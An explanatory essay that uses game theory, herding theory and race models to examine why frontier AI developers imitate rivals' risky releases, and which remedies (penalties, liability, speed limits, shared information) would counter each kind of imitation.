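# Why AI developers copy rivals' risky releases: rational equilibrium or herd behaviour

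## What does it mean for one AI developer to imitate another?

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, known as frontier models, and compete to release them. They test each new model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before releasing it, but a rival can win customers while they test. Developers often say they would be more cautious if their rivals were, and they often speed up after a rival does. Economics offers two broad explanations for this copying. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can explain it as a sensible response to competition. Theories of herding hold that developers converge on one action because others took it, and only some of these theories blame poor reasoning.

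Suppose developer A releases a powerful model in March. Developer B had planned three more months of safety testing for its own model, but cuts the testing short and releases it in April. This is a risky release, meaning that B deployed the model before doing safety work it would otherwise have done. Why did B release early?

In *Updating our preparedness framework*, from April 2025, OpenAI wrote that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. Under this written policy, a rival's release counts as a reason only if it has changed the situation OpenAI faces. B may have had a reason of that kind or a different one.

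### Four reasons to copy

A's release may have changed B's payoffs. Customers may be leaving B for A, or the dangerous ability may already be publicly available, so B's restraint would prevent less harm now than in February. Economists call the effect of one player's action on another's payoff a payoff externality.

A has tested its own model, so B may also infer from the release that A found nothing alarming. After enough releases by other developers, B might do best to ignore its own worrying test results, a situation known as an information cascade.

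B's executives may copy a release to protect their own positions. If they hold back and B falls behind, they alone take the blame, but if the whole industry releases and a disaster follows, they share the blame with many others. Copying for this reason is reputational herding.

Or B's managers may follow a rule, such as never falling more than a month behind the leader, without working out whether doing so benefits B this time.

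Payoffs, evidence and fear of blame can each lead a fully rational person to copy others. Devenow and Welch (1996), in *Rational herding in financial economics*, sorted models of investor behaviour into these three categories. Management scholars often use fewer categories. Lieberman and Asaba (2006), in *Why Do Firms Imitate Each Other?*, divided theories of business imitation into those based on rivalry and those in which firms follow others they believe are better informed.

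Observing that firms copy one another seldom reveals why they do it. Devenow and Welch describe evidence that the economist Raghuram Rajan gathered on New England banks. For many quarters, these banks put off setting aside more money against bad loans, despite mounting losses. Then the Bank of New England did so, and almost every other bank followed immediately. Rajan's explanation is that a bank that admits to bad loans alone looks badly run, while one that does so alongside others can blame the economy. But Devenow and Welch also list these write-downs among the events that information cascades may explain, and the timing fits either explanation. The banks were copying an admission of losses, so these mechanisms can spread prudent behaviour as well as reckless behaviour. Japanese soft drink makers bunch their product launches and duplicate one another's lines far more than American makers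 do, according to *Why Do Firms Behave Similarly?*, a study of that industry. A firm might match its equals to soften the rivalry between them or to save the cost of finding out what sells, and either motive would lead to much the same products.

### One choice, two sets of payoffs

A small example shows the difference between real imitation and behaviour that only resembles it. Two developers, A and B, each choose between Test (finishing the safety work first) and Release (shipping now). The payoffs measure how good each outcome is for a developer, counting everything it cares about, including profit and its own exposure to a disaster. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

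**Version 1: a prisoner's dilemma**

| | B tests | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A releases** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A player's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what it expects the others to do. If B expects A to test, B gets 3 from testing and 4 from releasing. If B expects A to release, B gets 1 from testing and 2 from releasing. Releasing gives B one point more either way, so B doesn't need to guess what A will do. A faces the same payoffs, so both release.

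That outcome is an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. It is the only equilibrium in this game, and it gives each developer a payoff of 2 when both could have had 3.

B would have released even if A had kept testing, so B did not imitate A here, even if its release came a month later and newspapers called it a response. A's release lowered B's payoff by two points whichever action B took, so releasing remained one point better for B than testing. A payoff externality can therefore be large without giving anyone a reason to copy.

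For the second version, suppose the shared risk is higher. A lone risky release is now more likely to cause an accident or a public backlash that also damages the company responsible, so releasing alone yields 2.5 instead of 4.

**Version 2: a coordination game**

| | B tests | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| **A releases** | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If A tests, B now does better to test as well, getting 3 rather than 2.5. If A releases, B still does better to release, getting 2 rather than 1. (A second release would presumably add to the danger and lower the 2 somewhat, but the argument holds as long as it stays above 1.) This time B's choice depends on A's, and a rational B copies whatever it expects A to do.

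The two developers' releases have become strategic complements, meaning that a release by one makes releasing more worthwhile for the other. B loses half a point by releasing when A tests and gains a full point by releasing when A releases. Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer coined the term in *Multimarket Oligopoly* (1985), a paper about firms that compete in several markets. If the effect is strong enough, the result is a coordination game, in which each player wants to do what the other does and there are two or more equilibria. Here, it is an equilibrium for both developers to test, and also for both to release.

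The familiar statement "we would be more careful if our rivals were" can be an offer to sign a binding agreement or a prediction of how the company would respond if a rival held back. The offer is sincere in both versions of the game, because each company gets 3 when both are careful and 2 when neither is. The prediction is true in the coordination game but false in the prisoner's dilemma, where a company gains by going ahead when its rival holds back.

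Which version describes AI development is disputed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider states that might race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning systems at least as capable as the best humans at every cognitive task. They present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and restraint alone 0. They then argue that racing is more dangerous than its supporters think, and that winning may not bring the domination its supporters expect. Their revised matrix lowers racing alone to 3, level with mutual restraint, and mutual racing to 1. They conclude that racing is no longer the better choice in every case. This result is fragile because racing and restraint are worth the same against a rival that holds back, while racing is worth more against a rival that races, so any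 doubt about the rival's restraint makes racing the better choice. Their payoffs are exactly on the border between the two versions above. They also argue that a state's own restraint makes its opponent less likely to race, an effect that no fixed matrix can show.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) derive both situations from a single model of two competing firms, in which a disaster would permanently end the profits of both. The result depends mainly on the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. When the hazard rate is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. In a middle range both are equilibria, as in the coordination game, and when the rate is high only restraint is an equilibrium. So people who disagree about whether developers are trapped or merely badly coordinated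 may actually disagree about how dangerous the technology is to the companies themselves.

### How much trust does testing require?

In the coordination game both developers prefer the outcome in which both test. Whether they get there depends on what each believes about the other. Let *p* be the probability, in B's judgement, that A will test. B's expected payoffs are:

- from testing, 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*
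- from releasing, 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 0.5*p*

Testing is at least as good when 1 + 2*p* ≥ 2 + 0.5*p*, or *p* ≥ 2/3. B should test only if it thinks the probability that A will test is at least 2/3.

A developer that has no idea what its rival will do, and so treats testing and releasing as equally likely, expects a payoff of 2 from testing and 2.25 from releasing. That makes Release risk dominant, meaning that it is the best action in a symmetric two-player coordination game when the other player is equally likely to do either. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who introduced the idea, contrasted it with payoff dominance, which describes the equilibrium that everyone prefers. Here, the payoff-dominant equilibrium is for both developers to test. Either developer can still choose to release without being greedy or confused because, compared with matching its rival, it loses a full point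 if it tests and the rival releases, but only half a point if it releases and the rival tests.

The two-thirds figure comes from the chosen numbers and is not an estimate of anything in the industry. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers to rely only on the ordering of the payoffs in their tables. The ordering is enough to show that the coordination game has two equilibria, but the threshold also depends on the payoffs' sizes. With the other payoffs held fixed, it equals 1/(4 − *c*), where *c* is the payoff from releasing alone. At *c* = 2.9, a developer must be about 91% sure that its rival will test for testing to be worthwhile. At *c* = 2, it needs to be only 50% sure, and when *c* is below 2, Test becomes the risk-dominant choice. Small differences of opinion about how badly a lone release could backfire therefore produce large differences in how sure a developer must be that its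 rival will test.

The calculation treats the two choices as simultaneous, but in the opening story B saw A's release before deciding. In the coordination game, B's copying is easy to explain once A has released, but A's release is harder to explain. If A knew that B would match its choice, A would get 3 for testing and 2 for releasing, so it would test. A rational A that releases first must therefore doubt that B would join it in testing, or have payoffs different from those in the table. One reason for doubt is that a release is public and hard to undo, while a company that is testing today can release tomorrow, so A can't see B test once and rely on it to continue.

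### Rational and irrational herding

Many people can behave alike at the same time without herding. Devenow and Welch point out that investors may all buy the same stocks because the same news reached each of them separately. Two AI developers might likewise release in the same month because both received new chips in the spring. Devenow and Welch reserve the term "herding" for patterns that can lead a whole population to a worse decision than the best one available. Joint release in the coordination game fits this description, since each developer releases because it expects the other to, and both end up with a payoff of 2 when 3 was possible. Both can reason correctly at every step and still end up there, so a bad collective result doesn't prove that anyone made an error.

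"Rational" here means choosing a best response given one's information and beliefs, even if that information is incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes a more demanding standard, the textbook "economic man", who has complete information about his options, foresees their consequences perfectly and can solve the resulting optimisation problem. The economist Herbert Simon proposed replacing this figure with behaviour suited to the information and computing capacity that real organisms have. His programme, called bounded rationality, covers decision-making by limited calculation and rules of thumb. Here the term also includes systematically mistaken inference.

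A rule of thumb can be sensible. Devenow and Welch place it between the extremes of investors who follow each other blindly and decision-makers who respond correctly to distorted incentives or poor information. People in between copy because working everything out would take too much effort. The rule "stay within a month of the leader" may serve B well in most years.

In the coordination game, a developer with that rule behaves like one that calculates, and they differ only when circumstances change. Suppose the danger grows until releasing after a rival is worth 0.5 instead of 2. Testing is worth 1, so it is now better for B even after A has released. The calculating developer stops copying, while the one with the rule continues. To tell them apart, researchers need evidence from situations like this, or from inside the company, where minutes and messages may record the reasons given for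 a decision. Devenow and Welch made a similar complaint about finance in 1996. Researchers had concentrated on prices and trades, which are easy to obtain, and had little data on how investors communicated with one another.

It also matters whether the payoffs are the company's or its executives'. An executive who copies a rival to protect a career may be acting rationally at the company's expense. Following the herd harms the firm in Rajan's model of bank lending, but benefits it in another reputational model that Devenow and Welch survey, by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein.

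### Why the reason matters

Each reason for copying calls for a different remedy. In the prisoner's dilemma, assurances don't help, because B would gain a point by releasing even if it knew for certain that A would test. Only a change in the payoffs helps, such as a penalty of more than one point on every risky release. In the coordination game, credible evidence that A is testing would be enough without a penalty if it raised B's confidence above two-thirds. Alternatively, a penalty of just over a quarter of a point would make Test the risk-dominant choice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separated steps in a comparable way. He committed the company to admit outside evaluators unilaterally, but left limits on the rate of progress to coordination across the industry.

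If B copied A because it took A's release as evidence of safety, the direct remedy is to let B see A's test results. A penalty would also slow B down, but it would hold back safe models along with dangerous ones. If B's executives copied A because they feared being wrong alone, one remedy would be to persuade the directors and investors who judge them to consider whether a decision was sound on the evidence available, rather than how the company fared against its rivals.

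A developer that copies from habit needs someone to make it compare the payoffs of releasing and testing. The comparison would stop the copying if the danger has grown enough that testing is the better response even to a rival's release. In a prisoner's dilemma, releasing is the better response, so the comparison would give managers a sound argument for continuing to copy.

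## When does it pay to match a rival's risky release?

Developers usually decide how much testing to do and how long to wait before releasing. Economists have built models in which each developer picks a point between full speed and full safety. *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), is an early example that later authors still cite.

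### The first race model

In the report's model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so any increase in safety slows a team by the same amount. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

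Armstrong and colleagues solved for the equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know. For *e* = 1 and µ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams add to the danger because they lower each team's chance of winning. A team's carelessness matters only if it wins, so the less likely it is to win, the less it loses by cutting safety. Enmity between teams (*e*) also adds to the danger, and with two fully informed teams, halving it lowers the risk from 42% to 23%.

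The effect of teams knowing each other's capabilities is harder to guess. Suppose both teams know that the leader is ahead by 0.3. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must lower its own safety to *s* − 0.3, so winning is worth *s* − 0.3 to it. Losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. It stops competing once *s* falls to 0.3/*e*, so the leader settles at that level. When *e* is 1, this narrow lead makes the leader certain to win, but with a 70% chance of disaster. Teams that know nothing about each other's capabilities can't compete over a narrow gap in this way.

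Both results have exceptions. When teams know only their own capabilities, the weak ones take the risks. In that case, adding teams makes the race safer if capability matters much more than risk-taking, because a weak team is less likely to win. When enmity is low and capability matters little, full information can be safer than private information.

### Leaders, laggards and what they know

In this model, knowledge does harm on average across all possible gaps, but discovering a particular gap may make the race safer. With two teams and the numbers in the table, the gap is greater than 1 in a quarter of cases, and a leader who knows the gap is that large takes no risk.

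Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, applied the same three information conditions to states racing to field a dangerous military technology. They found that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of victory. Drawing on earlier models, they also describe two ways better information can reduce risk. An actor that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability, and accurate information would correct the mistake. An actor that learns it is far behind may drop out.

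Whether a laggard holds back or takes the risk depends on how far behind it is and how much it fears losing. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when states deploy a technology before they have learned to minimise its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard avoids the risky technology until it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is close behind, it cuts corners on safety to have a chance of winning, and the shared danger falls if it catches up. A laggard's risky release therefore need not be a copy of a rival's, because the laggard may deploy first to make up for being behind.

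### How far should a developer follow a faster rival?

Armstrong and colleagues calculated where a race ends up. A simpler contest shows how strongly one developer should react to another on the way there. Each developer puts a share *x* of its effort into speed and 1 − *x* into safety. Its chance of winning is its speed divided by everyone's total speed, and a winner gets to enjoy the prize with probability 1 − *x*. Losing and disaster are both worth 0. Against one rival with speed *y*, a developer's expected payoff is

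(1 − *x*) · *x*/(*x* + *y*).

A little more speed raises the chance of winning but makes the prize less safe. The two effects balance when *x*² + 2*xy* − *y* = 0, which gives the best response

*x* = √(*y*² + *y*) − *y*.

| Rival's speed *y* | Best response *x* |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 1.00 | 0.41 |

A developer's best response rises with its rival's speed, so the imitation is real and rational, but it is only partial. Once *y* is above about 0.08, a developer should add less than a point of speed for each point its rival adds. If A jumps from 0.33 to 0.60, B should add less than five points. Even if the rival abandons safety altogether, the best response is a speed of only 0.41. If the rival is very cautious, the best response is to go faster than it does.

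Rearranging the formula shows that, at the best response, the ratio of speed to safety, *x*/(1 − *x*), equals the probability that the other developer wins. A faster rival is more likely to win, but that probability can't exceed 1, so the best response never puts more than half of a developer's effort into speed.

The same rule holds for *n* developers if we replace the single rival's probability of winning with the probability that any other developer wins. If all developers are alike, that probability is (*n* − 1)/*n*, and the equilibrium speed is (*n* − 1)/(2*n* − 1). The speed is 1/3 for two developers and 4/9 for five, and it approaches 1/2 as the number of developers grows. The winner's speed *x* is also the probability that the prize is lost, so the risk rises from 33% with two developers to 44% with five.

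But copying weakens as the number of developers, *n*, grows. Near the equilibrium, when one rival speeds up by one point, a developer speeds up by 1/(2*n*(*n* − 1)) of a point. This is a quarter of a point with one rival and a fortieth of a point with four. A crowded industry can therefore be fast and dangerous even though each developer barely reacts to any single rival's moves. If developers with four rivals each were found to respond strongly to every rival's releases, this contest model would not explain it.

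### Does a crowded race make developers more reckless?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts effort towards speed, which raises the chance of catastrophe if one of them reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI).

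In Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda's model, reaching AGI has a positive expected payoff for a firm below a critical market size, but firms race even above that size, where the expected payoff is negative. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well compete and hope to win (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026). In the toy contest, the winner's disaster doesn't harm the losers, so no firm races when its expected payoff is negative.

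Rivals in this model should also slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution, and all of them can end up better off. The toy contest shows a weak form of this effect. If A could bind itself to a speed of 0.28 instead of 0.33, B's best reply would be 0.32. A's expected payoff would rise by only about 1%, and B's by about 9%.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, models players who each choose how loosely to restrict their technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but a catastrophe hits everyone if any player passes a danger threshold that nobody knows in advance. The overall risk therefore depends only on the loosest player. Any player stricter than its loosest rival gives up competitive strength without reducing the risk, so it does better to loosen its restrictions to match that rival's.

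As a result, all players choose the same level in every equilibrium where they don't randomise, even if some want victory much more than others. The player that wants victory most determines which levels can last, because it has the most to gain by going further. Everyone choosing the maximum is always an equilibrium, since no player can reduce the risk by holding back alone. Safer equilibria may also exist, unless a small advantage in strength almost guarantees victory.

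In Polborn's model, the worst number of competitors is two, provided that no player values winning more than it fears catastrophe. With more rivals, a small loosening is less likely to change who wins. In Polborn's example, risk rises in proportion to looseness, and a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good. If strength is quite decisive, the formula gives a 42% chance of catastrophe in the best equilibrium for two players and 32% for five.

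The models give different results on crowding because they represent safety differently. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, safety and speed draw on the same limited budget, which shrinks for each firm as the industry splits among more firms. This fits staff and computing power, which a developer can't use for both at once. In Polborn's model, one careless player cancels everyone else's care, and restraint uses no resources, which fits a safeguard that a developer can switch off. Developers make both kinds of choice, so neither result settles whether AI would be safer with fewer companies.

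### Release now, or let the rival find out?

A release may also show whether a product is safe, which can give a competitor a reason to wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release in the first period, or test privately and decide in the second. A safe product earns a monopolist a profit of 1 per period. An unsafe one costs its maker a liability and leaves the market. Firms that release together split the profits and the liability. A firm that releases a safe product alone in the first period keeps more than half of the market when the other enters. The two products may share flaws because developers build on similar foundations.

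Suppose first that private tests find every flaw. An early release then yields no information that testing would not, and Choi and colleagues assume that it loses money on average in its first period. Two firms acting together would wait. Now let each product have a 20% chance of being unsafe, set the liability at 4.5, and give the risks a correlation of 0.5. A firm that releases early and alone expects to lose 0.1 in the first period. If it would then keep 60% of the market, and both periods count equally, the model gives these total payoffs, with A's first:

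| | B waits | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0.44, 0.44 | 0.37, 0.41 |
| **A releases early** | 0.41, 0.37 | 0.39, 0.39 |

This is another coordination game, in which both firms would be better off if both waited, but both may release early. Choi and colleagues call this outcome a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out.

With these numbers, copying is the best policy only if the early firm would keep between about 57% and 64% of the market. Whatever B does, A does better to wait if the share is below that range and to release early if it is above, as in the prisoner's dilemma. A very strong first-mover advantage therefore makes firms race regardless of what their rivals do, rather than imitate them. The range exists because of the debatable assumption that two firms that release together each bear half of the first-period loss. If B's release left A's liability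 unchanged, A would have less reason to join in.

When tests are weak and the two products share the same flaws, A can do better by letting B take the risk than by matching its release, because A would learn everything about its own product from B's. In some cases only one firm releases early, and in others neither does, even though they would earn more together if one of them did. Choi and colleagues find that, for a given first-mover advantage, the outcome depends on how likely the products are to be unsafe. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is higher, they wait too long for each other, and when it is higher still, they both wait, as they would if they coordinated.

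A firm may release second because it is driven by market share or because it waited to learn from its rival. A firm that waited to learn releases only if the rival's product turned out to be safe enough, while a firm driven by market share releases before anyone knows whether it is.

### Deploying at an expected loss

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) draws on real-options theory, which puts a value on the right to postpone an irreversible investment. Uncertainty normally makes waiting more valuable. Tan asks what happens when two players compete for a single prize and a failure by either would ruin both.

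Let the prize be worth *V* and deployment cost *I*. The system is safe with probability π, and otherwise each player suffers damage *D*. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

- for the player that deploys first, π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- for the other player, −(1 − π)*D*

The damage appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better than following whenever *V* exceeds *I*/π, however large *D* is. But leading has a positive expected value only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

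With *I* = 1, π = 0.8 and *D* = 20, players deploy at an expected loss when the prize is between 1.25 and 6.25. Doubling the damage raises the upper limit to 11.25 and leaves the lower limit unchanged, so a worse catastrophe widens this range.

Inside the region, at *V* = 3, the first player to deploy expects −2.6 and the other −4. If nobody deployed, both would get 0, so a player who was sure that its rival would wait should wait too. Tan argues that the race is already under way and therefore takes the rival's acceleration as given. The finding that the size of the catastrophe does not deter a player depends on that premise. It holds only if the player believes that somebody will deploy anyway, with the same chance of disaster.

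When a player believes that its rival's system is more dangerous than its own, its gain from going first rises by *D* times the difference in safety. Tan calls this increase the saviour premium. In the example, a player that rates its own system 80% safe and its rival's 70% safe gains an extra 2. That is more than the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing. The damage no longer cancels, so a player that fears catastrophe more has a stronger reason to hurry.

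### How much of the speed comes from competition?

A developer might move fast for reasons other than winning, such as impatience for profits. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a model of three labs to separate these motives from the desire to win. The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human experts in every scientific field. Each lab chooses once how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three.

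Slower progress leaves more time for safety research. Gan calculates how much one more month must reduce the accumulated hazard before a lab accepts the delay. The answer is 8.3 percentage points for a racing lab, made up of three parts:

- 0.25 points for discounting, because later profits are worth less
- 0.50 points because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own work creates for the industry
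- 7.5 points for the contest, because a head start improves the odds of winning the prize

A shared rule that maximised the labs' joint value would require only the 0.25 points. In the main scenario, racing labs finish the takeoff in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while labs following the shared rule take 69 months with a 6% chance.

The contest's share of the responsibility depends on how much of the danger from their own work the labs take into account. If each lab still ignored two-thirds of that danger, abolishing the contest would close 91% of the gap between those two risks. If the labs counted all of it, the contest would account for only 39% of the gap. The average of the two figures is 65%. In a milder scenario with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the average falls to 44%.

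Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, not from measurements, and assumed that racing labs devote half of their computing power to capability research. The strength of competition was then set at the level that makes this half a lab's best response to its rivals. The 7.5 points are therefore how strong competition must be if labs that calculate correctly race at this speed. Habit or herd behaviour could produce the same speed under weaker competition, and the calculation cannot distinguish these explanations from a rational response to stronger competition.

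Labs in Gan's model also may or may not imitate a rival that slows down. The slowdown improves the other labs' chances of winning, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe, but a further head start may also raise their odds by more than before. For small changes, they slow down too if the prize is large relative to the value each lab would keep without it, and speed up if it is small. With three labs, the dividing line is a ratio of 3, which is exactly the ratio in Gan's main scenario, so the others do not respond to a small slowdown there. They do respond to a large one. If one lab cuts its research almost to nothing, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of computing power to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three labs.

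### What would stop this kind of copying?

A developer that copies a rival because it benefits from doing so will stop when the benefit disappears. In the toy contest, if a winner whose AI fails must pay a penalty equal to the prize, the equilibrium speed for two developers halves, from 1/3 to 1/6. Each developer would still raise its speed by a quarter of a point for every point its rival added, so the penalty slows the race but doesn't end the imitation. Sharing the prize also slows the race. If the loser receives a quarter of a successful winner's prize, the equilibrium speed falls to 1/4, and as the loser's share approaches half, the speed falls towards zero.

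Tan arrives at the same two remedies. To make the first player wait until deployment benefits both, its private liability would have to be twice the damage *D*, because it would otherwise ignore the rival's loss. No company could pay that much for a global catastrophe, and no court would survive to enforce payment. Tan therefore proposes a deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys without independent safety certification, whether or not anything goes wrong. Even a deposit too small to make the first player wait that long would raise the threshold. Alternatively, guaranteeing the follower about 44% of the prize would be enough in the numerical example above.

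Choi and colleagues argue that liability can align the industry's joint interest with society's, but that firms may still race each other. Preventing that race means weakening the first mover's advantage or making the firms' technologies less alike. They doubt that governments have good tools for either, so they see a case for direct rules on risky deployment, such as the European Union's AI Act.

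A speed limit that binds every developer avoids the weakness of restraint by one company. If both developers in the toy contest had to stay at 0.2, each would expect 0.40 instead of 0.33. The limit needs enforcement, because a developer whose rival stays at 0.2 does best by moving to 0.29. Audits alone would be less effective. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising internal controls and outside audits but no limit on speed. Gan argues that the accord leaves the incentive to race intact. In Gan's model, when every lab must devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, up from 5%, the labs put all the rest into capability research. The risk falls from 75% to 54%, but it would fall to 4% if a common rule also governed their speed. Stafford and colleagues describe a similar reaction among states, which may respond to a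 safer technology by deploying riskier versions of it.

Policies that change the number of competitors or their resources are less dependable. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can help, but a merger that left two firms would create Polborn's worst case. According to the Harris School, giving firms more resources can improve safety when there are few firms, so a cap on computing power could backfire. It also reports that a cautious government project could make private firms more careful.

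Gan finds that, even without a limit, the labs would slow to the common pace if they all published their capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each lab's research would add to a danger that it bore in full. In practice, labs would publish late or hold some work back, and foreign rivals would read whatever they published.

According to Tan's analysis, inspections that reveal each competitor's progress would help for only part of the race. The leader can wait while inspections show that its rival is years from deployment, but once they show that one side is nearly ready, the other has a reason to deploy an unsafe system first.

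## Can rational developers stop together if they distrust each other?

In most of the models above, each developer chooses its speed once. Real developers watch each other and can change speed. In two papers, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh examine whether this would let rational developers slow down together. In the first paper, a developer that stops can never restart, but in the second it can.

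### When does stopping pay?

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two developers whose technology advances at the same steady pace until they stop. A developer's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The risk of disaster at any moment depends on the more advanced of the two technologies, and a disaster permanently ends both developers' profits. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears, and each keeps earning from what it has already built.

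Suppose a developer continues for one more moment. All its later profits grow by a small percentage, but it also runs a small risk of losing them all. It should stop when

proportional gain in profit from its own progress ≤ hazard rate.

The discount rate doesn't appear because the gain and the risk apply to the same stream of future profits.

The size of the gain depends on how advanced the rival is, and Fudenberg and Koh use two cases to bound the outcome. The lower bound is where a monopolist would stop, because its rival never advanced beyond the starting point. The upper bound is where a developer would stop if it were level with its rival and wrongly assumed that the rival's technology would advance no further. In a July draft, Fudenberg and Koh described this as a firm that persistently and mistakenly believes its rival is about to stop. Such a firm overestimates the profit from continuing,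 so the danger must be high if even this firm would stop. When developers see each other's stops immediately, development ends between the two bounds in every equilibrium.

The bounds can be far apart. In one of the paper's examples, a developer earns a share of a prize that grows with its own technology at a rate of 0.3. When the developers are level, a little progress also increases a developer's share at a proportional rate of 0.5, for a total gain of 0.8. The hazard rate at technology level *t* is 0.2e^(0.4*t*). These formulas give the following results, including the point at which the developers would stop if a contract bound them to stop together:

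| Stopping point | Gain from progress at that point | Technology level | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding contract | 0.30 | 1.0 | 22% |
| Monopolist (lower bound) | 0.43 | 1.9 | 44% |
| Frozen rival (upper bound) | 0.80 | 3.5 | 78% |

Under the contract, neither developer can gain share from the other, so progress is worth only the 0.3. Without the contract, both developers in this example continue to the upper bound. They can't stop together any earlier, because either would do better to wait a moment, see the other stop and go on alone. The race resembles the prisoner's dilemma up to that level and the coordination game beyond it. Perfect visibility solves only the coordination problem, and disaster has probably already happened by the time the race gets that far.

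### Why neither developer passes the upper bound

The proof uses backward induction, which means solving a game from its last decision to its first.

1. Suppose A has stopped and B reaches the upper bound alone. B's rival really is frozen now, so B's gain from further progress no longer exceeds the hazard rate. B stops.
2. Suppose instead that both are still developing when they reach the bound. A knows that if it stops, B will see this and, by step 1, stop immediately. Stopping therefore gives A a safe future in which it is level with B.
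3. If A continues, the best it can hope for is that B stays where it is and adds no danger of its own. Even then, A's extra profit would not make up for the hazard. If B advances too, A does worse still.

A therefore stops, and B reasons the same way. The argument also works for more than two developers, because each time one stops, a smaller group faces the same problem.

A doesn't need a promise from B, because B's self-interest is enough. In the coordination game at the start, A could not be sure that a rival testing today would still be testing tomorrow. A permanent, visible stop removes that worry. But the proof requires B to see the stop at once and respond rationally, and A to be certain that B will.

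It also requires the danger to end when development ends. If models that already exist remain dangerous, stopping avoids only the further increase in the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh show that the stopping condition then becomes

gain from progress ≤ *λ*′/(*r* + *λ*),

where *λ* is the hazard rate, *λ*′ is the speed at which it rises with technology, and *r* is the discount rate. In the example above, the right-hand side never reaches 0.4, while the gain for two level developers stays at 0.8. The proof then sets no upper limit at all.

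### What if news of a stop arrives late?

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a developer finds out only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. They study a case in which the hazard is already so high that both developers would stop immediately if each could see what the other was doing.

Let the unit of time be a year. A developer's own progress raises its profit at a rate of *α* = 0.5, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of *β* = 0.25, the hazard rate is *λ* = 1, and the discount rate is *r* = 0.1. These are the paper's illustrative values. (They break its stated assumption that *r* exceeds *α* − *β*, but every payoff used here is still finite.) A developer's payoffs, in multiples of its current annual profit, are:

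| What happens | Formula | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop now | 1/*r* | 10 |
| Both race until disaster | 1/(*r* + *λ* − *α* + *β*) | 1.18 |
| It stops and its rival never does | 1/(*r* + *λ* + *β*) | 0.74 |

If the rival will stop as soon as it learns that a developer has stopped, stopping first is worth between 0.74 and 10, depending on how long the news takes to arrive. When the average delay is long enough to push this value below 1.18, endless racing is an equilibrium, because each developer expects the other to respond too late. There may also be equilibria in which both stop, but the developers are not guaranteed to reach one.

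The critical rate of detection is *rα*/(*λ* − *α* + *β*), which is 1/15 here, or an average delay of 15 years. At that rate, the rival has only a one-in-sixteen chance of noticing the stop before disaster strikes. Stopping is still worth the risk because racing is worth so little when disaster is expected within a year. With a less dangerous technology, the rival would have to notice sooner.

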